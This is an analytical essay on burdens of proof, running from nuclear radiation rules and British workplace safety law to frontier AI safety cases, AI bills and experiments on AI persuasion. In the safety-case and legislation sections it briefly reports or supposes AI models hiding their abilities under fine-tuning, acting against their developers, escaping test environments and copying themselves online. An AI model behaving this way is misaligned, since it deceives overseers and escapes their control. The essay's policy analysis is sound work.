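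In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025). It states that the model lacks a sound scientific basis and leads regulators to demand protection against doses below natural levels. It also objects, much as Sunstein might, that other energy sources carry risks too. The order told the Commission to reconsider both the model and a principle based on it, which requires operators to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" even when they are already under the legal limit. The Commission was given 18 months to finish revising its rules.

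The Commission proposed new rules in July 2026. An order from the president had put the linear model in question, but the Commission kept the model because it found no alternative with scientific consensus behind it, a test much like "clearly superior". It also rejected the idea of a single dose below which no precautions would be needed, citing a 2020 analysis that concluded that a threshold for cancer, if one exists, is no higher than 10 mSv. The yearly limit for workers is 50 mSv.

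The Commission proposed to drop the duty to reduce doses further than the limit requires. It argued that operators and inspectors had come to treat every available reduction as compulsory, with no reasonable stopping point. Ho Nieh, its chairman, compared the duty to a rule that drivers must obey the speed limit and also go as slowly as reasonably achievable, according to Texas Public Radio's *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule* (2026). Under the proposal, the limits for workers and the public would stay the same, with some exceptions, and operators would have to take specified precautions as doses approach them.

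Under the linear model, a worker who received the full 50 mSv in one year would have about a one in 200 chance of getting cancer from it, and after ten such years the chance would be about one in 20. The limit is therefore tolerable largely because most workers stay far below it. The Commission expects them to stay there, and Boston 25 News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) notes that work in areas with more radiation is slower and more expensive. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, told Texas Public Radio that the change would remove an incentive to maintain protective practices.

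The Commission estimates in its draft analysis that the industry would save about $9.5 million a year. That is small compared with the severe costs described in the order, but the analysis does not quantify some effects, and new reactors that would not otherwise be built could be worth far more. The Department of Energy has already removed the principle from its own rules. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that the Commission's final rules were due in November 2026.

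### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

American officials concluded that "reasonably achievable" was too vague to enforce, but British safety law has relied on a similar phrase for more than 50 years and makes the accused bear much of the uncertainty. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and others affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable".

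As with nuclear reactors, an employer may leave a risk in place only if the money, time and trouble of removing it would be grossly disproportionate to the risk. The courts had set this test in 1949, in *Edwards v National Coal Board*, after a fall of rock killed a miner. Suppose ten press operators each face a one in 10,000 chance of death every year, and a guard would remove that risk for 20 years. The guard would prevent 0.02 deaths on average, worth £40,000 if we value preventing a death at £2 million. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the guard if it cost £60,000. British law would probably require it at that price, which is only one and a half times the benefit, but would not require it at £1 million. The Act sets no ratio, so an employer cannot be sure whether the law requires a guard priced between the two.

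Under section 40 of the Act, the prosecutor must first prove beyond reasonable doubt that the employer exposed people to a risk. The employer must then prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it was not reasonably practicable to do more, and loses if the evidence on this point is inconclusive. Section 40 extends the division of the burden of proof that the House of Lords had made for an injured worker's claim in *Nimmo* to criminal cases.

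In *R v Davies* (2002), an employer argued that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The Court of Appeal upheld the section, partly because the employer had chosen to run the business and was best placed to know what precautions it had considered and what they would have cost. In *R v Chargot* (2008), a dumper truck had overturned and buried its driver, and nobody could establish exactly why. The House of Lords held that the prosecutor did not have to identify a particular failing. A court can therefore hold an employer responsible under section 40 for an accident whose cause is unknown, provided the risk was real.

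That condition has some practical effect. Without it, anyone who ran a school would have to justify every flight of steps there. In *R v Porter* (2008), a headmaster had been convicted after a three-year-old pupil jumped from some steps at his school, was injured and later died. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because the prosecution had shown only the ordinary risk of a child playing on steps.

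Deaths at work in Britain have fallen by more than 80 per cent since 1974, but employment in mining and heavy industry has also fallen steeply, so the figures can't show how much section 40 contributed. Section 40 has also become harder to justify. The court in *Davies* took into account that the offence led to a fine and not to prison, but in 2008 Parliament allowed prison sentences of up to two years for such offences without changing the burden of proof.

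## Who must show what about a frontier AI model

A British employer has to justify the precautions it leaves out. Developers of frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose ones, could long say that they needed few precautions because their models were too weak to do great harm. That was easy to believe in March 2024, when Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues judged in *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* that the AI systems of the day seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe in any plausible setting. In September 2026, OpenAI put one of its models in its safety policy's highest danger category for hacking. Between those dates, developers had to decide what to presume about models that were no longer clearly weak but that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

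Clymer and colleagues sort arguments that an AI system is safe into four kinds, using the example of a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), because he is in jail (control), because he does not steal (trustworthiness), or because a credible head of security says it is safe (deference). An inability argument is the simplest, since it doesn't depend on the jail or the robber's character. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) observed that developers were then relying largely on inability, whether or not they said so.

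### How an inability argument works

Goemans and colleagues work through an example about hacking. Here is a shortened version, with invented scores:

1. The developer sets a threshold. It lists ways to do serious harm with the model, each with an attacker, a method and a target, and begins with the easiest. In one, a person without technical expertise looks for weaknesses in the software of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The model crosses the threshold if it makes this amateur as effective as a "cybersecurity apprentice".
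2. The developer chooses proxy tasks, because testers can't attack a real power grid. These are "capture the flag" exercises, in which the player has to find a string of characters hidden in a practice system. Suppose that out of 100 exercises, amateurs with only an internet search solve 10 and apprentices solve 40. The threshold is then a score of 40.
3. Testers try to draw out the model's full ability. They reword its instructions, give it tools such as a web browser, write software that lets it work through many steps, and train it on worked solutions. They stop when more effort brings little improvement. Suppose that neither the model alone nor an amateur using it ever solves more than 18 exercises.
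4. The developer adds a margin for improvements that other people may make after release. If it expects better tools to add at most 15 exercises over the next year, the score stays below 40, and the developer claims inability for that year.

The developer starts with the easiest attacks because a model that can't help with those probably can't help with harder ones. In a sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the margin covers a year of better instructions and tools, plus further training that uses more than a tenth of the computing power of the original training. Once improvements exceed the margin, the developer has to write a new safety case. Clymer and colleagues suggest measuring the margin with easier versions of the dangerous task. If a model can manage only the second of five stages of a cyberattack, the developer can see how far it is from completing the attack.

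A developer that publishes its model's weights needs a larger safety margin, because its safety case has to cover anything people later do with the copies.

### Finding no danger and ruling it out

Now suppose that amateurs with a newer model solve 30 exercises. The testers still haven't found a dangerous ability, because 30 is below the threshold of 40. But the same allowance for better tools brings the total to 45, so the developer can't rule the ability out.

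| Exercises solved | Dangerous ability | If the reviewer presumes safety | If the reviewer presumes vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 25 | Ruled out | Treat as safe | Treat as safe |
| 25 to 39 | Neither found nor ruled out | Treat as safe | Treat as dangerous |
| 40 or more | Found | Treat as dangerous | Treat as dangerous |

The presumption matters only for models in the middle row, but models that are improving quickly have to pass through that row. Chance also widens the range of scores that fall in it, because a model that scores 30 on 100 exercises could easily have scored 21 or 39.

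One success shows that a model has an ability, but to show that it lacks the ability, testers have to argue that nobody could draw it out. Clymer and colleagues consider supervised fine-tuning the best available method. People carry out a proxy task, and testers train the model to imitate them. If the model still fails, that is strong evidence that it lacks the ability. But it might also fail because there were too few examples, because the training went wrong, or because the examples left out an approach that would have worked for the model. A sufficiently advanced model might also resist the training to hide what it can do. Clymer and colleagues write that researchers don't yet understand well when the method works.

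Goemans and colleagues also raise doubts about the testers. A government may have a secret collection of software flaws, which would make better training material than anything the testers have. Commercial pressure may tempt a company to choose tasks its model does badly. A lower threshold compensates for some of this, but it also widens the gap between finding no evidence of danger and ruling it out.

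Like the argument about the factory press, the template depends on complete lists. Two of its claims are that the developer has identified every important reason why testers might underestimate the model, and has checked everything relevant about the proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues leave both as assumptions without evidence. There are no tasks to test for kinds of cyberattack that nobody has thought of, so the developer promises to watch for them after release and take the model offline if necessary. The argument then relies on the developer reacting in time rather than on the model's inability. Goemans and colleagues point out that the harm may come too fast, and that a company has strong reasons not to shut down its own product.

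An inability argument also gets weaker as models become more capable. Clymer and colleagues think it can be very strong for a weak model such as GPT-2, a language model from 2019. But they expect that a model able to do half of the mental work in a large economy, measured by value, would also have some of the dangerous abilities. For instance, it could probably earn money and copy itself across the internet. A developer that succeeds in building the highly capable model it wants to sell will therefore lose its simplest argument for safety.

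### Precautions without a finding

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy tied its precautions to what its models could do. If Anthropic could not show that a model was well below a capability threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. It applied this rule to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. As Anthropic explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), it had not established that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But it could not clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to obtain a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic released the model with stronger protection against theft of its weights and with filters against requests for help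 with such weapons.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for its user. The company treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, a category for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could. In February 2026, OpenAI also treated a programming model as High in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*.

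These presumptions of vulnerability were relatively cheap, because neither company withheld its model. Suppose that safeguards cost 0.05, on the scale where withholding a sound model costs 1 and releasing a flawed one costs 500, and that they prevent nine-tenths of the harm. They are then worth having if the chance of a flaw is above

0.05/(0.9 × 500) ≈ 0.011 per cent,

or about one in 9,000. A company would need extraordinary evidence of inability to justify leaving them out. It is much harder to infer from these decisions what a company would do if the only adequate precaution were to keep the model off the market.

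A precautionary label also changes what the developer has to prove. Once the developer presumes that a model could help someone make a weapon, it needs a control argument, which has to show that filters and monitoring will stop people who try to get past them. That is harder to show than whether the model has the ability. The label can also mislead outsiders who count "High" labels to measure how fast AI is advancing, because they will include models that were labelled for lack of evidence along with models that have the ability.

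Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity, the category above High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first model to cross the Critical threshold, and two days later it began releasing it to selected organisations. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said it would give only a small group of testers access to the full abilities. If OpenAI had presumed that Astra was below Critical until proven otherwise, it would have used the model under weaker controls for another three and a half weeks. This one case doesn't show how often developers who cannot rule out a dangerous capability later find that the model has it.

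Under OpenAI's policy, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had already criticised treating unreleased models as completely safe. Staff may misuse a powerful model, the model may act against its developer's wishes while in use inside the company, and thieves may steal the weights. METR therefore wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities earlier and to forecast them before training. The 2026 escapes from test environments support its argument, because a safety case written just before release would have come too late to address them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, extends the idea of a safety case to training.

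Anthropic had meanwhile weakened its commitment on what it would do if it could not show safety. In its earlier policy, it pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped this pledge, and according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A serious argument for this change is that withholding one company's model prevents little harm if a rival is about to release a similar one. But the burden of proof then depends on how close rivals are, and they are most likely to be close when they are racing. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead.

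### What lawmakers presume

Under Articles 51 and 52, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if the developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk, but the presumption stands if the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated. The developer then has to test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The presumption is only about what the model can do, and the developer does not need permission to release it.

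A voluntary code of practice from 2025 describes how developers can meet these duties. It allows lighter treatment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Roughly, the new model must score no higher on tests of the relevant abilities, and the developer must have no reason to foresee new dangers from it. The developer can then, for example, skip outside evaluation for that risk. This saves effort on minor variants, but any mistake in the first assessment carries over to every model that relies on it.

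The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law at the beginning of December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The bills before Congress differ greatly in where they place the burden of proof.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. According to the bill tracker BillTrack50, large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and pay for yearly independent audits. The very largest would also face continuing assessment by licensed outside organisations. These duties would require developers to produce evidence, but the government would have to find danger before it could stop a model. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), the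 Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would need only a preliminary determination. PolicyRisk reports that a provisional order could lapse after about 45 days, while a final order would generally last up to 90 days and be renewable.

Anthropic confirmed on 16 October that it was circulating its own draft bill. Under the draft, the government could halt an AI model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* adds that the danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would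 have 72 hours to report such a danger to the Commerce Department, which would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to stop the model.

The two bills differ most in what happens to a model while Commerce and the developer dispute whether it is dangerous. The model can be suspended during the dispute under the FRONTIER Act, but can keep running until a judge decides under Anthropic's draft. British regulators of oil platforms and chemical works had defaults that differed in the same way. In The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

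Anthropic's draft would also bar any other federal agency from suspending a model. Export restrictions halted access to two of Anthropic's own models from 12 June 2026 until 1 July, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* A judge would protect developers from politically motivated suspensions, which are a real danger when one official can stop a company's main product. But the judge would probably have to rule on evidence that the developer understands far better than the government does.

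Both bills use the word "imminent", and their effect depends heavily on how officials and judges read it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines an imminent catastrophic risk only as a "present or impending" one. If a judge took the word to mean that a catastrophe was more likely than not, the threshold for stopping a model would be 250 times the 0.2 per cent calculated earlier. California's statute, as published on CounselStack, already defines catastrophic risk with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but it requires the risk to be "foreseeable and material" and does not mention imminence. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to be able to make companies close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe is imminent.

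Three other proposals use different triggers:

- The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the incident must happen outside structured testing and that the bill covers only systems offered to others. OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face two days before the bill's introduction, but that attack began inside a test with an unreleased model.
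- The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would put models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations through tests run by the Department of Energy. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* gives the fine for releasing a model without complying as at least $1 million a day.
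- Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a permanent ban on "superintelligence". According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), their definition includes systems that match or exceed human cognitive abilities.

| Rule or proposal | Trigger | Presumption | Who can rebut it | What it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
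| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | The model has high-impact capabilities | Developer | Arguments that the Commission finds sufficiently substantiated |
| EU code of practice | A new model covered by those duties | It needs a full assessment | Developer | Showing that it is similarly safe or safer than an assessed model |
| FRONTIER Act (suspension) | Signs of an imminent catastrophe | The model may stay in use | Secretary of Commerce | A written finding, or a preliminary one for a provisional order |
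| Anthropic's draft | Signs of an imminent catastrophe | The model may stay in use | Commerce Department | Persuading a federal judge |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | The model may stay in use | Department of Homeland Security | An order after consulting other officials |
| Risk Evaluation Act | More than 10²⁶ training operations | The developer may not release the model | Developer | Taking part in the tests and handing over materials |
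| Sanders–Casar ban | Meeting the definition of superintelligence | The system is too dangerous to build | Nobody | Nothing would be enough |

Most of these rules require developers to supply information, which puts regulators in a better position than American chemical officials were in under the 1976 law. The rules differ on whether a developer may release a model when that information is inconclusive. Only the Sanders–Casar ban would keep a system off the market whatever its developer could show. The Risk Evaluation Act allows release only if the developer takes part in tests.

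The computing thresholds are presumptions in the sense discussed earlier, since an unknown fact (what a model can do) is inferred from a known one (how much computing went into it). A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be above the European threshold and below the American ones. The amount of computing is easy to measure and hard to dispute, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less of it, so a fixed threshold will miss a growing number of dangerous models.

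Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November 2026, but Donald Trump, who has rejected calls to slow AI down, is still president. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects this to leave the scope and timing of any AI law uncertain. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act that would let stricter state laws survive, but had not published the new text by 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

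### Should developers have to show safety?

In the forum post *Reframing the burden of proof*, Akash (2023) argued that companies should have to prove their models safe, instead of auditors having to prove them dangerous. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil et al., 2024) developed this into a proposal in which a regulator would set a limit for each kind of risk and a developer would have to show that it stayed below every one. Its example limits are one in 100,000 for biological weapons made with AI and one in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration of power. Nuclear operators already work under comparable limits, and Wasil and colleagues think that AI developers should also have to show more than an absence of clear evidence of danger.

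Besides tests of a model's behaviour, they would accept evidence about its internal workings or how it was trained, and evidence that the developer protects the model's weights and is ready for emergencies. But they conceded in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety case. Their example limits also don't specify a time period. If a model stays in use for ten years, a limit of one in 100,000 per year allows about ten times the risk of a limit of one in 100,000 over its whole life.

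Critics reply that the proposal, taken literally, is a ban, because nobody knows what a proof of safety for a large AI model would look like and so no developer could supply one. A regulator that wanted to avoid a ban might accept thousands of pages of documents, or proof of something narrow, such as that the model never uses a particular insult, but neither would have much to do with catastrophes.

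Requiring developers to show that a model is safe amounts to a ban only when the model is too capable for an inability argument and the developer has no adequate alternative. A developer could easily have shown that GPT-2 was safe by arguing that it was too weak to be dangerous, and many small models could pass the same way today. Clymer and colleagues rated sixteen arguments that a developer could use on practicality, strength and applicability to very powerful systems, and none received the top rating on all three. Someone who thinks such systems might cause a catastrophe may regard a temporary ban on them as the right result. Supporters should then defend it as a ban, including what people would lose by going without the models, rather than present it as a documentation requirement.

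Suppose a regulator will accept a 0.1 per cent chance of catastrophe, and the best tests available leave a 2 per cent chance that a model has hidden harmful aims and would act on them. The developer would then have to show a sceptical reviewer that its safeguards would prevent 19 out of 20 of the resulting catastrophes. It would also have to protect the weights from the most capable governments. If very powerful models arrive within a few years, companies will probably not have such evidence in time, and a company that stopped to gather it would fall behind rivals that did not. A careful company might even believe that the world would be safer if it kept up. Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause fits this prediction.

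Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof and that people should object when developers can't meet it. But it predicts that emphasizing safety cases will by default lead developers to write bad ones. The safety case for the Nimrod aircraft is an example of a bad one, written by people who already believed the aircraft was safe. A risk report at least wouldn't require its writers to reach a favourable conclusion. But unless a rule specifies what happens when the reported risk is high or unknown, the developer goes ahead with the model by default.

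Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a "risk case" against the model, which a regulator would compare with the developer's safety case. They want the regulator to fund the experts, so that at least as much effort goes into the risk case as into the safety case. This would help with one-sided evidence, but the regulator would still need a rule for which side loses when evidence is missing, such as when neither side can show whether a model is hiding its abilities.

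Others worry about who gains power if developers need permission. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argued that strict licensing and surveillance of models would probably be ineffective or worse, because they would concentrate power in ways that could not last. The expense of proving safety could be enough to concentrate power. If a safety case costs $20 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends a thousandth of its revenue on it, while a new company with $10 million can't afford to compete. Governments would also gain power, since officials could refuse licences for reasons unrelated to safety.

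Wasil and colleagues can't dismiss this, because they list concentration of power as a risk. By the consistency test that Steel applies to precautionary rules, a regulator that makes developers show they won't concentrate power should also ask whether its licences would. Unregulated competition might also leave a few companies in control of the strongest models, so the test doesn't settle the matter in Howard's favour. But it does mean that the effects of licensing belong in W, along with the lost benefits of the models.

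An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act would have made regulators count such benefits. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *The Great American AI Act* (2026) called precautions acceptable if a model's anticipated benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. On a simple reading, a company that expected $100 billion in benefits could justify a 1 per cent chance of a $5 trillion disaster, because the expected loss is $50 billion. Most of that loss would fall on people outside the company, even though the company would get much of the benefit.

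Several of the bills exempt small companies to limit the burden on them. The AI Kill Switch Act covers a system only if the computing used to train it cost more than $100 million. If an operator offers the system to others, the operator must also have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. This answers part of Howard's objection, but revenue is a poor sign of danger. A new company could release a very capable model before earning anything, and the bill would not cover that model in its first year on the market.

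## Should human minds be presumed open to manipulation?

The rules for frontier models mostly concern hacking, weapons and systems that escape control. AI may also do harm by changing what people believe or do through persuasion, deception or manipulation. This danger is called influence risk. The attack surface of a system that talks to people includes its users' minds as well as its software. No engineer designed those minds, and nobody has listed the ways they can fail.

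Some people who worry about AI conclude that we should treat minds as security engineers treat software, and presume that someone can exploit them.

### From behavioural data to a burden of proof

In the form that has circulated on AI safety forums, the argument has five steps:

1. Large internet platforms record how billions of people behave, down to how fast they scroll past a post.
2. Software can experiment on those people automatically. It shows different posts to different users, measures their reactions, and shows more of whatever works. Nobody needs a theory of why it works.
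3. Human judgement evolved in very different surroundings and probably has weaknesses that such a search would find. One candidate is the fear of losing status. If everyone who defends an idea in public looks ridiculous, others may avoid thinking about it, so a manipulator could discredit the idea by promoting its silliest supporters.
4. A company or government that found such a weakness would hide it, because it needs unsuspecting subjects and the trick may stop working once people know about it.
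5. We should therefore expect little public evidence of manipulation even if it is widespread, and anyone who claims that our minds are safe bears the burden of proof.

Platforms hold a lot of such data, and they can run experiments that universities can't. A researcher needs two groups of about 157,000 people each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a post raises support for a policy from 50 to 50.5 per cent. A platform with a billion users could run about 3,000 such comparisons at once.

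But an automated search needs something to measure. A platform can record within seconds whether someone clicked on a post, but it can rarely tell whether he changed his mind about immigration, and it never has access to his ballot. Software that searches for posts that get clicks may not find the ones that change opinions. A platform could instead survey its users or infer their opinions from what they write later, but both methods are slower and less accurate than counting clicks.

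The claim that successful manipulators would hide is plausible, but it has the defect that Herley found in much security advice, because no observation could refute it. A lack of exposures is still some evidence. Suppose that, if secret manipulation programmes exist at all, there are 20 of them, each with a 10 per cent chance of exposure over ten years. The chance that all 20 stay hidden is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12 per cent.

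Someone who initially gave the programmes a 50 per cent chance of existing should lower that to about 11 per cent after ten years without an exposure. If each programme had only a 1 per cent chance of exposure, the estimate should fall only to 45 per cent. How much we can infer from the lack of exposures therefore depends on how well such organisations keep secrets, which outsiders can only guess.

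### Are minds as fragile as software?

Critics reply that minds are sturdier than software. An attacker who finds the right flaw in an operating system can take complete control of the computer, and the same attack works on every identical copy. Human weaknesses rarely give an attacker that much control. Junk food exploits an evolved taste for sugar and fat, but someone who can't resist it eats somewhat more than he should and otherwise runs his own life. People also differ, so a message that moves one may annoy another. And an attacker can't practise on a copy of his victim, as he could with a factory press's controller.

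Supporters of the argument answer that nobody needs complete control to do great harm. Religions, political parties and nationalist movements have persuaded people to ruin their lives or to kill, using ordinary methods such as speeches and peer pressure. Small shifts can matter too. In an election with 5 million voters, moving 0.2 per cent from one candidate to the other changes the gap by 20,000 votes.

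This answer is a good reason to think that H, the harm from a flaw, is large. But its supporters would still need measurements to show that data and software have made people easier to manipulate than they were in the age of speeches.

### Presuming manipulation without claiming it

Some supporters also claim that intelligence agencies have probably already used such techniques to steer people away from particular subjects. A rule about the burden of proof can't establish what those agencies did, just as a regulator's refusal to approve a press doesn't show that the press is faulty. Finding ridiculous people who defend a serious idea doesn't establish it either, since almost every idea attracts some. If 95 per cent of ideas have foolish supporters without anyone's help, and every idea under attack has them, then finding them raises the odds of an attack by only about 5 per cent.

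Presuming that human minds are open to manipulation may be reasonable, depending on what people do because of it. Suppose manipulation would do someone £10,000 worth of harm. A webcam cover that costs about £2 is worth buying if it removes more than a 0.02 per cent chance of that harm. If social media is worth £1,000 to him, he should give it up only if doing so removes more than a 10 per cent chance. He could therefore accept the presumption, buy the cover and keep his accounts.

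Someone who presumes that others have tampered with his judgement has only that judgement to examine it with, whereas a security engineer can examine a suspect server from another computer. He should also doubt the reasoning that led him to the presumption, and he can easily dismiss anyone who disagrees with him as a victim of manipulation. Controlled experiments are more useful because they compare people who met a persuader with similar people who did not, so nobody has to trust their own impression of whether they changed.

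### How far AI moves people in experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments so far. In these, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A typical combination of model and method moved opinion by 9.4 points, and the researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination would move it by 15.9.

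A shift of 9.4 points does not mean that 9.4 per cent of people changed sides. Someone who moves from 20 to 29 still disagrees with the statement, while someone who moves from 45 to 54 now agrees with it.

The models were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive in conversation than when participants read a 200-word message from the same model. However, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) reported that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 participants that plain AI-written messages changed attitudes even on polarised subjects such as a ban on assault weapons.

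Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, tested whether AI models could change opinions about candidates in real elections, which might be harder to change than opinions about policies. They ran experiments before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and a fourth on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. In the American election experiment, according to Scientific American, more than 2,000 adults rated their preference between the candidates from 0 to 100. Supporters of both Donald Trump and Kamala Harris moved towards the opposing candidate after talking with a model that argued for that candidate. The dialogues had only three to five rounds, but the effects were larger than researchers usually report for political advertising. About a third of the effect remained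 more than a month later.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (June 2026, since revised), compares AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues and had eight hours of paid preparation, and the best could win £1,000.

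| Persuader | Average shift in opinion, compared with a chat about a neutral topic |
|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Forty-three of the debaters returned for coaching and studied what the AI would have said at each point in their earlier conversations, but they were still less persuasive than the AI. The researchers also estimated each human persuader's effect separately, and none of the estimates was as high as the average for AI.

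In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6p, and AI increased it by 21.3p. This is real behaviour, although it is much easier to give away part of a small bonus than one's savings.

AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The experiment did not let anyone copy and paste, so a human campaign that can send prepared material quickly might close some of the gap.

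Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 of the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months after their conversations. The shift caused by AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the shift caused by human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. They also detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months after the first. A lasting shift of two points from one short conversation is still notable, but it is far from control of someone's mind.

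### What an automated search found

In their 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues also tested, on a small scale, whether software can search for weaknesses in judgement. They trained a model on 56,283 conversations to predict how far each possible reply would move a person's opinion. At every turn, the chatbot then wrote at least 12 replies and sent the one predicted to move the person's opinion furthest.

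The search helped weaker models most. It added about 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of openly available models, enough to make one that can run on a laptop as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger model. It added only about 0.6 points for the leading commercial models. The premise is therefore correct in that the software found better ways to persuade without a psychologist's help, but the gains were modest.

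Giving the models personal information helped even less, adding 0.43 points on average. Some models received a participant's initial opinion and written reasons for it, and others also used facts such as age, sex and party. Argyle and colleagues likewise found no clear gain from customised messages. But *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* notes that most scholars accept that tailored messages can persuade, though some dispute the underlying assumption that different groups respond differently to the same message.

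These results are fairly strong evidence against the idea that a few personal details give a chatbot great power over someone. They are weaker evidence about a platform with ten years of data on the same person. Hackenburg and colleagues also chose among replies to a single set of instructions, and they think a wider search would probably do better. The experiments don't show whether much more data would reveal something qualitatively different, and the public can't check, because the platforms hold the data.

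The search mostly favoured replies with more checkable claims, and it found no hidden trick of the kind the argument predicts. Instructions to provide facts and evidence worked best. Two methods that psychologists had recommended, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their experiences, did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could.

Changing one's mind after hearing a lot of evidence is a weakness if the evidence is false and the listener can't tell, but it is not obviously one otherwise. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes. That is one every 23 seconds, faster than anyone can look them up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. Participants whose partner made a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the partner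 had lied. The correlation was only 0.05, where 1 would be perfect detection.

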